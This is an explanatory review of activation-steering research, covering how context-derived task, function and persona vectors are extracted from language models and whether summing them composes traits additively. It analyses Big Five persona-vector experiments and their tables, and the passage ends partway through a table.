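# Adding and Composing Context-Derived Vectors for Personas and Traits in Language Models

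## How a context becomes a vector, and what adding two vectors means

What a language model writes depends on its context, the text it has already received. A system prompt (an instruction placed before a conversation) that asks for a cheerful tone makes the replies cheerful, and a few worked examples of translation make the model translate. The context has this effect through activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The activations under a cheerful prompt differ in a fairly regular way from the activations without it. Researchers can record that difference as a vector, a single list of numbers. When they add the vector to the activations of a model that never received the prompt, the replies often become cheerful.

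Additive composition means adding two or more context-derived vectors in the expectation that each will have the effect it has alone. For example, adding a vector that makes a model cheerful to one that makes it concise is meant to make the model both cheerful and concise. This can fail through interference, where one vector changes the effect of the other. One form of interference is cancellation, where two vectors point in partly opposite directions and weaken each other.

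The expectation has a precedent in older systems that assigned one vector to each word, where "king − man + woman" gave a vector close to the one for "queen". *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) gives this example as background to the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction among a model's activations, so that moving the activations along that direction strengthens the concept. Whether vectors for whole personas and tasks combine as predictably is an empirical question. Nearly all the evidence comes from models of about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with open weights, which let anyone inspect and alter their internals. The largest commercial systems are much bigger, and these results may not carry over to them.

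### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. The vectors then pass through layers. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has 28 layers, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has 32. In models of this size, each vector is typically a few thousand numbers long. The residual stream is the running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to.

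Each layer does this in two steps. The survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, writes them as follows, with x for the residual stream as it enters the layer:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Attention carries information between token positions, and the feed-forward block works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Adding a vector at layer 20 is therefore the same kind of operation that the layers perform.

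However, each block's output is not a linear function of the stream. Attention distributes a fixed total weight over the tokens, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others, and the feed-forward block passes its numbers through a nonlinear function. Most models also rescale the stream before each block, which Zhang and colleagues omit from their equations for simplicity.

An activation is therefore identified by its layer and token position. Tokens in these models can't attend to later tokens, so the last token of a prompt is a natural place to extract a vector because its activation can draw on the whole prompt. In chat models, a template inserts extra tokens to mark where the user's text ends and the assistant's turn begins. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* notes that the number of these tokens varies between models and can change the best position for extracting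 a vector.

### Task vectors: substitution and addition

The earliest of these methods used demonstrations. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, studied prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a capable model completes with "Yellow". They proposed that the earlier layers compress the demonstrations into one activation at the final arrow, and that the later layers apply it to the query.

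To separate the two stages, they ran the demonstrations with a dummy query, "Plum", so that the activation at the arrow could not depend on the real query. They recorded this activation, called the task vector, at an intermediate layer. (The term is also used, unrelatedly, for the difference between the weights of two versions of a model.) Then they gave the model a prompt containing only a new query and an arrow, and replaced the arrow's activation at the same layer with the task vector. Across 18 simple tasks with one-token answers, seven open models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters kept around 80 to 90% of the accuracy they reached with the demonstrations in the prompt. Without the replacement, the prompt containing only the query and arrow yielded only 10 to 20%.

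This operation substitutes the task vector for whatever the arrow's position held before. The query survives only because it sits at its own position, where attention in later layers can still reach it. Hendel and colleagues also substituted a task vector into prompts that demonstrated a different task, and the vector mostly overrode the context instead of blending with it. When the prompt demonstrated "give the next letter" and the vector was for "convert to upper case", the model converted to upper case 77% of the time. When the prompt demonstrated the past tense and the vector was for gerunds, the model produced gerunds 95% of the time.

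Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, averaged the last-token activations of many prompts that demonstrated one task. They added this average to the residual stream of a prompt with no demonstrations, rather than replacing the activations there. Adding it at layer 12 of GPT-J produced correct antonyms 24.3% of the time. They then built a "function vector" from the average outputs of the ten attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) with the largest measured causal effect on performance. Over six tasks, adding the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy without demonstrations from 5.5% to 57.5%, while adding the plain average of activations raised it to only 9.5%.

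Compared with the 80 to 90% from substitution, that last figure suggests that a whole activation can work as a replacement but work poorly when added. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different tasks and layers. The difference might arise because a whole activation contains much besides the task, such as the format of the prompt, and adding it combines all of this with similar content already in the stream.

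For the purposes of combination the difference is decisive. Two substitutions at the same layer and position cannot coexist, because the later one erases the earlier. Two additions can. Zhang and colleagues accordingly treat replacement ("patching") and vector arithmetic as separate methods, and write the latter as

h ← h + α·v

where h is the activation, v the vector and α the coefficient, the number that sets the strength. A positive coefficient pushes towards the concept and a negative one away from it. Task vectors can enter a sum too, if a researcher averages or adds them first, though a single task vector already has trouble when the demonstrations mix several tasks.

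### In-context vectors

An in-context vector also comes from demonstrations, but it is built from the differences between paired inputs and outputs, such as a toxic sentence and its polite rewriting. The model processes both texts in each pair, and the input's activations are subtracted from the output's. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (Saglam, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the in-context vector as the first principal component of these differences, the direction that best summarizes them. Some versions use the average difference instead. The vector is then added to the model's activations during generation, usually at all layers and every token position.

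Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, found that these vectors depend heavily on how the demonstrations are formatted. On Llama 2-Chat with 7 billion parameters, a vector for capitalising words did no better with the original format than using no vector (25.9% accuracy against 28.8%). When they recast the pairs as questions and answers, with a random string as the wrong answer, accuracy rose to 66.5%. On a different task, the same format raised the share of positive continuations of negative reviews from about 24% to 86.5%, but made the text markedly repetitive. Vectors from different samples of demonstrations also had very different effects at the same strength.

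These results suggest a risk in adding two such vectors. If each vector contains the style of its demonstrations as well as their content, the sum contains unwanted style from both.

### The persona vector recipe

The persona vector applies the idea of a difference to character traits. It is the mean activation of responses that show a trait minus the mean activation of responses that suppress it. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used a pipeline from 2025 that needs nothing but a verbal description of the trait. They applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, for the two poles of each Big Five dimension (the standard five-part description of personality in psychology). For "outgoing", the steps run like this:

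1. A strong language model writes five pairs of contrastive system prompts. One prompt of each pair calls for outgoing behaviour and the other suppresses it.
2. The same model writes forty questions likely to bring the trait out, half for building the vector and half for testing it. It also writes a rubric by which a judge model scores each response from 0 to 100.
3. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, while the researchers record its residual stream.
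4. The researchers average the activations of the outgoing responses, average those of the suppressed responses, and subtract the second mean from the first. This gives one candidate vector for every layer.
5. They test candidates from several layers on the held-out questions and keep the layer with the strongest effect.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, give a worked example for altruism, again on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They combined 50 moral dilemmas with five altruistic and five selfish prefixes, and kept a pair of responses only if the judge scored the altruistic one at 50 or more and the selfish one below 50. Without such a filter, responses in which the model ignored its instructions would dilute the contrast. They then averaged each response over all its tokens before taking the difference of means, because, according to *SYNC* (2026), a persona is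 carried by the whole response rather than any single token. Subtracting cancels what the two responses to the same question have in common, such as the topic.

Subtraction cancels only what the outgoing and reserved answers have in common. If outgoing answers also tend to be longer or more informal, those differences become part of the "outgoing" vector. Two trait vectors can therefore overlap because the traits are related, or merely because both kinds of answer tend to be long.

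Researchers also vary other parts of the method. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes vectors from the average over the prompt, the last prompt token and the average over the response, and reports its experiments with the response average. *BILLY* (2025) contrasts each persona with a neutral prompt ("You are a helpful assistant") rather than an opposite, so its vector runs from the model's default behaviour to the persona. The standard vector runs from the suppressed trait to the expressed one. Two papers may therefore report "a persona vector" for the same trait but measure it from different starting points.

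The choice of layer can matter more than any of this. Feng and colleagues tried five of Qwen's 28 layers, all with a coefficient of 1, and averaged the judge's scores over their ten traits:

| Layer | Average trait score | Score for "careless" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 9.0 |
| 15 | 56.9 | 15.6 |
| 20 | 71.4 | 84.4 |
| 25 | 56.7 | 17.5 |

The carelessness vector works almost only at layer 20. It hardly works at layer 10 even by itself, so a failure to combine it with another vector there would be weak evidence that the two can't be combined.

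### Three tests of composition

"The vectors add" can mean several things, and it helps to keep three tests apart.

The shift test asks whether the sum matches the shift that the combined context produces. Record the activation with no instruction, with "be cheerful", with "be concise", and with both together. Subtracting the activation with no instruction from each of the others gives three shifts, d_A, d_B and d_AB. The part that addition leaves unexplained is the interaction term:

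interaction = d_AB − (d_A + d_B)

If the difference between d_AB and the sum is zero, the contexts add exactly. Otherwise, researchers can measure its size or compute the cosine similarity between d_AB and the sum, which is 1 when both point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Some interaction is expected because two instructions in one prompt share a fixed total of attention weight. This test only compares recorded activations and doesn't inject any vectors into the model.

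The behaviour test is whether injecting the sum produces both behaviours. Feng and colleagues added their "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors, gave the steered model a personality questionnaire recast as everyday scenarios, and found high scores on both matching dimensions. High scores are weak evidence unless they are compared with the unsteered model's scores. With no vector, the same model already scored 90.8 for compassion on the judge's scale, so a compassionate reply from the steered model may not be due to the vector.

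The level test is stricter than the behaviour test. To pass, each trait must keep the level it reached alone, so the test requires a run with each single vector at the same coefficient. A pair of vectors that took each trait halfway to its solo level would pass the behaviour test but fail the level test. Feng and colleagues held "outgoing" at a coefficient of 1 and varied "compassionate". The extraversion score was 85.0 with the "outgoing" vector alone and 85.6 with both.

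A sum can pass one test and fail another. It may differ substantially from the shift caused by the combined prompt and still produce both behaviours, if more than one activation leads to them. Even a sum that matches the shift almost perfectly at one layer may do little when injected, because the real prompt acts at many layers and positions and the injection at only a few. Claims that traits "compose" are often based only on the behaviour test.

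### The geometry of two vectors

Part of the outcome follows from simple geometry. Take two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c, and add them with coefficients a1 and a2. The component of the sum along the first vector is

a1 + a2·c

and the length of the sum is

√(a1² + a2² + 2·a1·a2·c)

The term a2·c is the amount the second vector adds along the first vector's direction, whether or not that is intended. Suppose both coefficients are 1. If c = 0.3, the component along each vector is 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, which is 30% more than intended, and the sum has length √2.6, or about 1.61. If c = −0.5, the component along each vector is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is half of what was intended, and the sum has length √1 = 1, the same as either vector alone.

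Changing the coefficients could restore the intended push. The fourth column below gives the coefficient both vectors need for their sum to have a component of exactly 1 along each, and the fifth gives the length of that sum.

| c | Component, both coefficients 1 | Length | Coefficient for a component of 1 | Length after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.61 | 0.77 | 1.24 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
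| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

When two vectors partly oppose each other, restoring the full component along each one takes larger coefficients. At c = −0.5 both coefficients have to double, which makes the total push 2.00, compared with 1.41 for a perpendicular pair. Sun and Zhang saw coherence decline as they raised the coefficient. The model's stated reasons no longer matched its final choices, and it occasionally switched between English and Chinese. Unequal coefficients can eliminate a component entirely, as when a1 = 1, a2 = 2 and c = −0.5, which leaves nothing along the first vector.

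Real context-derived vectors seldom have length 1, so in practice a1 and a2 stand for the coefficient multiplied by the vector's length. For the same reason, coefficients from different papers are not comparable. Feng and colleagues multiply the difference of means without rescaling it. *VERS* (2026), which steers reasoning models, sets the coefficient relative to the length of the current state, so a value of 1 adds a vector as long as that state. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026), which adds directions for emotions, uses the same relative scale and puts the useful range at roughly -0.3 to 0.3.

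The same geometry applies when a vector is added to a state. For a relative strength s and an angle θ between the state and the direction, *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* says the state's length changes by a factor of √(1 + 2s·cos θ + s²). This is the formula above with the state in place of the first vector. Adding a perpendicular direction at s = 0.2 turns the state by about 11 degrees and lengthens it by only 2%.

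### From the injection site to the behaviour

This arithmetic holds at the injection site, the layer and positions where the vectors are added to the residual stream, but it does not describe the model's behaviour. Every later layer applies attention, nonlinear functions and rescaling to the altered stream before the model outputs a word.

Todd and colleagues have evidence of this from function vectors. A function vector makes the model perform its task when added in the early-middle layers, but has much less effect when added in the late layers. If the vector only nudged the model towards certain output words, adding it late should work about as well as adding it early, so they conclude that it triggers nonlinear computation in the layers in between.

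Trait scores show the same pattern. Feng and colleagues raised the coefficient of one vector from 0 to 1 to 2, adding the same amount to the stream at each step. The judge's score for "nervous" went from 13.0 to 45.6 to 96.8. For "careless", nearly the whole rise came in the first step, from 2.8 to 83.8 and then 96.2. "Dependable" stayed near 93 throughout, and "self-interested" rose only from 7.7 to 20.8, which they attribute to safety training. Some of this unevenness comes from the scale, which has to flatten out as scores approach 100, but that can hardly explain the slow start of "nervous" or the small rise in "self-interested". Adding a component at 0.5 instead of the intended 1 might therefore remove nearly all of a trait's effect or almost none of it, depending on where the trait's curve is steep.

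Steering can also move behaviour in the wrong direction. Sun and Zhang had their model divide $100 with another player. It gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with the altruism vector at a coefficient of 3. Negative coefficients made it slightly more selfish at first, but beyond −2 its offers rose again. The size of the effect can also depend on how altruism is measured. In a game about making amends, a coefficient of 5 tripled the judge's altruism rating but raised the actual payment by only half.

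During generation, the vector usually acts on every new token, and each new token becomes part of the context for the next, so a small early shift in tone can grow over a long reply.

Zhang and colleagues write that highly orthogonal (nearly perpendicular) directions can be combined robustly without disturbing unrelated capabilities. This is true at the injection site when c = 0, because neither vector has a component along the other. But it is a conjecture about behaviour, since later layers can turn two perpendicular inputs into overlapping effects, and only the level test can show whether they have done so.

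## Big Five trait vectors that combine with little loss

The strongest case for additive composition comes from PERSONA, a framework that Feng and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026. When they steered a model with vectors for "inventive" and "nervous" together, it showed each trait almost as strongly as it did with that trait's vector alone. They also claim that the trait vectors are "approximately orthogonal" and act independently. The evidence for this is weaker, partly because one of the traits they tested was close to its maximum score before steering.

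### Ten vectors for five dimensions

The Big Five dimensions are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. PERSONA has ten vectors, one for each pole of each dimension. The poles of extraversion, for example, are "outgoing" and "solitary".

Feng and colleagues wrote a short description of each pole and used another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to turn it into the contrastive prompts for extracting the vectors. The descriptions are broader than their labels. The one for "careless" includes being spontaneous and comfortable with improvisation, and the one for "self-interested" includes being sceptical and direct.

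One of the prompts for "consistent" is a request for traditional, established methods. The counterpart that suppresses "consistent" is a request for innovative, novel ones, so it is close to a prompt that would bring out "inventive". With prompts like these, the vectors for opposite poles should point in roughly opposite directions. Their cosine similarities are strongly negative, so the ten vectors are not ten separate directions.

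### The questionnaire and the judge

The experiments use two measures. The first is the trait score, which GPT-4.1-mini assigns on a scale from 0 to 100. The second is adapted from the BFI-44, a 44-item questionnaire in which people rate statements about themselves. Language models often describe themselves in ways that don't match their behaviour, so GPT-4o rewrote the items as everyday situations. For instance, a question about carelessness describes a job interview the next morning and asks how the model would prepare. GPT-4.1-mini then rates the answer from 1 to 5 for the trait.

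To check the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, three human experts rated 200 answers without knowing which coefficient had produced them. Their average rating had a mean correlation of 0.91 with the judge's. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave scores close to the judge's on the 0 to 100 scale. These checks support the judge's scores for single traits, but they covered answers steered with one vector at a time and don't establish that the judge is equally reliable when an answer mixes two traits.

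The paper's best-known result also concerns single vectors. On PersonalityBench, which has about 90 situational questions per dimension, Llama-3-8B averaged 9.60 out of 10 with PERSONA and 9.61 after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the trait). This is good evidence that the individual vectors work, but it does not test adding them together.

### Which layer, and how strong a push

In the layer test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering at layer 20 produced an average trait score of 71.4, well above the other layers. The unsteered model averaged 49.4, so steering added 22 points at layer 20 but only about 1 at layer 5. The trait "careless" accounts for nearly half of layer 20's lead over layer 15. "Dependable" and "calm" scored above 93 at every layer, so they did not affect the choice of layer.

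The other layers may still be able to carry the traits. The test used the same coefficient at every layer, but vector lengths can differ between layers, so some of the weak results may come from adding a vector that was too small for that layer.

The next table shows the judge's scores as each vector's coefficient goes from -1 to 2, where 0 means no steering.

| Trait | -1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
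| Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| Consistent | 27.2 | 51.1 | 69.2 | 79.5 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

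"Dependable", "compassionate" and "calm" score above 90 without steering, so a positive coefficient can hardly raise them. A coefficient of -1 lowers "calm" by 41 points, "dependable" by 25 and "compassionate" by 19, which shows that their vectors work. Researchers therefore have to use negative coefficients for these traits to test whether a second vector interferes with them.

The difficulty of inducing "self-interested", which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training, doesn't appear in every experiment. On PersonalityBench, the vector for low agreeableness brought Llama-3-8B to 4.75 out of 5, and a one-adjective prompt did equally well. The difference could come from the model, the questions or the scoring rubric.

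On the questionnaire, the correlation between coefficient and score exceeded 0.9 for most traits, which Feng and colleagues take as evidence of a linear response. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports nearly linear responses to Big Five vectors. But a high correlation does not guarantee a linear response, since it is 0.95 even for the uneven rise of "nervous" in the table above.

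### Adding "inventive" and "nervous"

This test used a coefficient of 1 for each vector, whether the vectors were applied alone or together. The judge also scored carelessness, because the "nervous" and "careless" vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.60.

| Vectors added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
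| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

The combination scored 87.9 for "inventive" and 44.8 for "nervous", compared with 88.4 and 45.6 when each vector was used alone. Each trait kept about 98% of its gain over the unsteered model. The drops of 0.5 and 0.8 points may be noise, since scores for the same settings differ by up to 1.9 points between the layer test and the coefficient table.

The pair therefore passes the level test. The test is fairly sensitive for "nervous" because its score climbs steeply around a coefficient of 1, so a 10% weaker push would have lowered the score by roughly 3 to 5 points.

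The side effects added up too. The "inventive" vector raised carelessness by 0.7 points and the "nervous" vector raised it by 7.7. Together they raised it by 8.4, exactly the sum.

This cross-trait effect is surprisingly small. If the "nervous" and "careless" vectors are about equally long, adding "nervous" at a coefficient of 2 has the same component along the "careless" direction as adding "careless" at a coefficient of 2 × 0.60 = 1.2. The "careless" vector raised carelessness by 81 points at a coefficient of 1, yet "nervous" at a coefficient of 2 raised it by only 15.4. Unless the "nervous" vector is much shorter, the cosine similarity badly overestimates how much one trait affects the other. The rest of the "nervous" vector must also affect how later layers process the overlapping part.

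Feng and colleagues conclude that correlations between the vectors do not undermine addition. Their test is too narrow to support this, because the vectors they added, "inventive" and "nervous", are nearly perpendicular. They never added "nervous" and "careless", the pair that overlapped. They also didn't test adding "calm" and "careless", whose cosine similarity is -0.71, although simple geometry predicts that these two would substantially cancel.

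The full set of ten vectors is also not "approximately orthogonal". Even apart from the opposite poles, "calm" and "dependable" have a cosine similarity of 0.75, and "outgoing" and "careless" have a similarity of 0.64. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) extracted its own Big Five directions and describes them as neither orthogonal nor independent.

Feng and colleagues attribute these overlaps to stereotypes in the training text, such as the idea that calm people are reliable. The extraction method could also contribute. The model is calm and dependable by default, so responses that suppress either trait depart from its ordinary style. Both vectors may then partly point back towards that style, whatever the model has learned about calm people.

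Steering also affects behaviour outside personality. Feng and colleagues tested the Qwen model on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. It gave unsafe responses 25.3% of the time without steering, 29.8% with "inventive" and 21.1% with "nervous". If these effects add, steering with both vectors should give a rate close to the unsteered one, but the published results cover only single vectors.

### Holding "outgoing" fixed and varying "compassionate"

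To test independence more directly, Feng and colleagues kept the coefficient of "outgoing" at 1 and set "compassionate" to -1, 0, 1 and 2. They ran each combination three times at each of layers 18 to 22. The table shows the results for layer 20, and its last column repeats the earlier scores for "compassionate" alone.

| Coefficient of "compassionate" | Extraversion, with "outgoing" at 1 | Agreeableness, with "outgoing" at 1 | Compassionate score, vector alone |
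|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 84.2 | 85.3 | 71.8 |
| 0 | 85.0 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| 1 | 85.6 | 96.2 | 95.9 |
| 2 | 86.1 | 98.4 | 97.1 |

Across all five layers, extraversion stayed within 1.2 points of its value with "compassionate" at 0. Extraversion could have fallen far below 85, so this is good evidence that "compassionate" doesn't weaken "outgoing".

The results from the five layers provide weaker confirmation than five independent results would. At each setting of "compassionate", the change in extraversion differs by at most 0.2 points between layers, although the 95% confidence intervals on the individual scores extend more than a point either way. Independent runs would normally vary more than that. Adjacent layers also have similar activations, so similar results are expected.

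Agreeableness is harder to interpret because it started at 91.0, so "compassionate" could add at most 9 points. Scores of 96.2 and 98.4 are compatible with full independence, but also with some interference, since the judge's scale compresses differences near the top.

A coefficient of -1 leaves room for a difference, and the difference is large. Applied alone, "compassionate" at -1 lowered agreeableness by 19.0 points (from 90.8 to 71.8). Combined with "outgoing", it lowered agreeableness by only 5.7 points (from 91.0 to 85.3). If the two experiments are comparable, "outgoing" removed more than two thirds of the effect, which would contradict the claim of independence.

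It is unclear whether the single-vector and combined scores are comparable. Both experiments use the same judge and scoring method, but the description of the combined one names neither the model nor the questions. Similar scores suggest that the model was the same: "outgoing" at coefficient 1 gives 85.0 in both experiments, and the agreeableness scores at coefficients 0, 1 and 2 differ by at most 1.3 points.

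The bigger problem is that each trait has its own set of questions, and the combined experiment had to score two traits. If it used the questions meant to bring out sociability, the model may have had fewer chances to be unkind, and its agreeableness score would have fallen less for that reason alone.

A simple overlap between the vectors does not explain the gap well. If "outgoing" contained some of the "compassionate" direction, it would offset part of the subtraction. By linear interpolation between the single-vector scores, it would have to supply about 0.7 units of "compassionate" to lift the agreeableness score from 71.8 to 85.3. The same 0.7 units should have raised the score to about 94 when the coefficient of "compassionate" was 0, but it was 91.0. Differences in the questions between the experiments or a nonlinear interaction in later layers are likelier causes. Running "compassionate"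 at -1 without "outgoing" on the combined experiment's questions would distinguish them, but the published design always keeps "outgoing" at 1.

A larger study suggests that this pair was unlikely to fail badly in any case. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 traits. They call a trait "natural" if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains little from it, and "steerable" if it starts lower and rises with steering. Some pairs of steerable traits collapsed, meaning both traits lost more than 20 points compared with steering each one alone, but no pair that included a natural trait did.

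By those cut-offs, "compassionate" is natural, while "inventive" and "nervous" are both steerable, so the near-perfect addition of "inventive" and "nervous" is the more informative result. But Zeng and colleagues gave both vectors a coefficient of 2.5, while Feng and colleagues used 1. The "inventive" and "nervous" pair may also have combined well because the steering was weak, although the coefficients are not directly comparable because the two models and sets of vectors differ.

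### PERSONA-FLOW: choosing a new sum at every turn

PERSONA-FLOW, the part of the framework meant for conversations, adds vectors in amounts that change with the situation. At each turn it works as follows:

1. The model reads a description of its persona, the user's latest message and a summary of its default personality. It then predicts an adjustment between -2 and 2 for each Big Five dimension.
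2. The system sets every adjustment smaller than 0.5 in size to zero.
3. For each remaining dimension, it takes the high-pole vector if the adjustment is positive and the low-pole vector if it is negative. It rescales the vector to length 1 and multiplies it by the size of the adjustment.
4. It sums the results and adds that sum to the residual stream at the chosen layer while the model writes its reply.

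An adjustment of 1 for conscientiousness and -1.5 for extraversion, for example, gives

v = 1 · dependable + 1.5 · solitary

where both vectors have length 1. (The paper's worked example of conflicting traits instead subtracts the high-pole vector.) The rescaling means that a coefficient of 1 here may be a much stronger or weaker push than in the addition tests, which used the original lengths. The 98% retention in those tests therefore doesn't automatically carry over.

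To evaluate the system, Feng and colleagues built a benchmark of 100 personas with eight turns each. In one turn, a food truck owner overwhelmed with work receives a business proposal. The unsteered model answers politely and in an orderly way. PERSONA-FLOW lowers conscientiousness, and the reply begins "Yeah, yeah, I hear you" before listing his troubles. GPT-4.1-mini compared the steered and unsteered replies for all 800 turns and chose the steered one overall in 73.2% of cases for Ministral-8B, 83.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and 90.8% for Qwen3-4B. On the depth and relevance of the content, it chose the steered reply in only 48.0% to 61.4% of cases, where 50% would mean no preference.

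These win rates may be too high because the comparison was not blind. The published judging prompt labels one reply "Steered" and the other "Non-steered", and puts the steered reply first. A judge model could favour a reply for its label or position. The judge did not automatically choose the steered reply, since the results for content were near 50%, but it could still have favoured that reply on questions of personality.

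Even a blind comparison would be weak evidence of additivity. The alternative was always a reply with no steering, so a win shows that the sum made the reply fit the persona better. It doesn't show that each vector in the sum kept its separate effect, or that the sum did better than its largest vector alone. On turns where only one adjustment reached 0.5, no vectors were summed, and the win rates don't separate these turns from the rest.

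Variations of the system give some indirect evidence. When Feng and colleagues allowed only adjustments of -1, 0 and 1, the overall win rate on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 83.4% to 75.2%, so the relative strengths seem to matter. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3, which lets more weak vectors into the sum, reduced the original win rate by 1 point, to 82.4%. Feng and colleagues attribute this drop to conflicting vectors, but with 800 comparisons the margin of error on each win rate is about 2.6 points, so the drop could easily be chance.

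The system also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only slightly, from 0.71 to 0.70. But PERSONA-FLOW predicted adjustments near zero for those questions, so the result is almost no evidence about whether a large sum of trait vectors damages the model's knowledge.

The unsteered model never received PERSONA-FLOW's five predicted adjustments, which contain useful information about the situation. Some of PERSONA-FLOW's advantage may therefore come from predicting which personality suits the moment rather than from the vectors themselves. A stricter comparison would give the unsteered model the same adjustments in words, such as an instruction to be less organised in this reply. Prompts can be strong competitors to vectors. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently overrode Big Five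 steering vectors.

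## Trait vectors that change other traits even when orthogonal

When Feng and colleagues added "inventive" to "nervous", the model stayed almost as nervous as with "nervous" alone. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, found a much stronger link between the same two dimensions. On Llama-3-8B, their openness vector changed the neuroticism score more than the openness score, even after they made all five trait vectors perpendicular to one another.

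They conclude that the Big Five traits are not independent in these models and that orthogonalising the vectors does not make them so. However, they injected each vector alone and never tested a sum of vectors. Their results show how far one vector disturbs other traits, but are only indirect evidence about additive composition.

### Vectors from labelled dialogues

The steering method comes from *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, which the same three researchers wrote with others. It departs from the persona vector recipe at almost every step:

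1. The model reads dialogues from BIG5-CHAT, a dataset with examples labelled high or low on each Big Five trait.
2. At each layer, the researchers record the residual stream at the last token, subtract the "low" average from the "high" average, and rescale the result to length 1.
3. They combine the layers into one direction per trait, giving more weight to layers that separate high from low well.
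4. They project the five directions onto the main components they share, to remove noise.
5. They add the vector at two layers. One is fixed for each trait and gets a weight of 0.8, and the other depends on the prompt and gets 0.2.

The resulting directions overlap considerably. In the earlier paper, their cosine similarities ran from -0.55 (agreeableness and neuroticism) to 0.68 (extraversion and openness).

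### Five treatments for the overlap

Bhandari and colleagues compared the unmodified vectors with five treated versions. In the formulas below, d_i is the vector for one trait, D holds all five vectors as rows, G is the table of their cosine similarities, and I is what G would be if the vectors were perpendicular. The last two columns are for Llama-3-8B, and a 0 in them means a value below 0.00000001.

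| Treatment | Formula | Largest overlap left | Signal retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram–Schmidt | d_i ← d_i − Σ (d_i·d_j) d_j, over all earlier vectors j | 0 | -1.00 to 0.63 |
| Selective orthogonalisation | The same, but only for cosines above 0.5 in size | 0.47 | 0.63 to 1.00 |
| Soft projection | d_i ← d_i − 0.5 (d_i·d_j) d_j, for cosines above 0.5 in size | 0.53 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| Regularised whitening | D′ = ((1 − γ)G + γI)^(−1/2) D | 0 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
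| Symmetric orthonormalisation | D′ = G^(−1/2) D | 0 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

"Signal retained" appears to be the cosine similarity between a treated vector and its original.

Gram–Schmidt takes the vectors one at a time and subtracts from each its components along the vectors already processed. The first vector stays as it was and later ones lose more, so the order matters. Symmetric orthonormalisation instead shifts all the vectors together, by as little as possible, until they are perpendicular. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.68, Gram–Schmidt turns the second until its similarity to its original is 0.73, while the symmetric method turns both and leaves each with a similarity of 0.93 to its original.

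Regularised whitening was meant to keep some of the overlap, with γ setting how much. It kept none, so γ was probably close to zero, making the treatment almost the same as the symmetric one. Comparing the two is therefore roughly like repeating one experiment. On Ministral-8B, none of the 25 scores differs by more than 0.33 points between them, so a gap of that size between other treatments may be noise.

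In the Gram–Schmidt results on Llama, steering meant to increase conscientiousness lowered it by 3.0 points, and steering meant to increase extraversion lowered it by 3.1. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the order of the traits. But Gram–Schmidt can't reverse a vector, since what remains after the subtraction never points away from the original. A more likely cause is that software routines for QR decomposition, a standard way to compute the same result, may return vectors with their signs flipped.

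### Effects on the target and on other traits

The researchers asked each model interview-style questions from the Big Five Inventory, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5. Each effect below is the rating when steering towards the target trait minus the rating when steering equally strongly away from it, so the largest possible effect is 4 points. Each cell lists the effect on the target trait, then the largest effect on any other trait.

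| Target | Llama, unmodified | Llama, symmetric | Ministral, unmodified | Ministral, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1; neuroticism -3.5 | 2.9; neuroticism -3.0 | 3.3; agreeableness 3.3 | 3.1; agreeableness 2.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9; neuroticism -2.9 | 2.9; agreeableness 2.6 | 2.2; neuroticism -2.0 | 2.4; agreeableness 2.0 |
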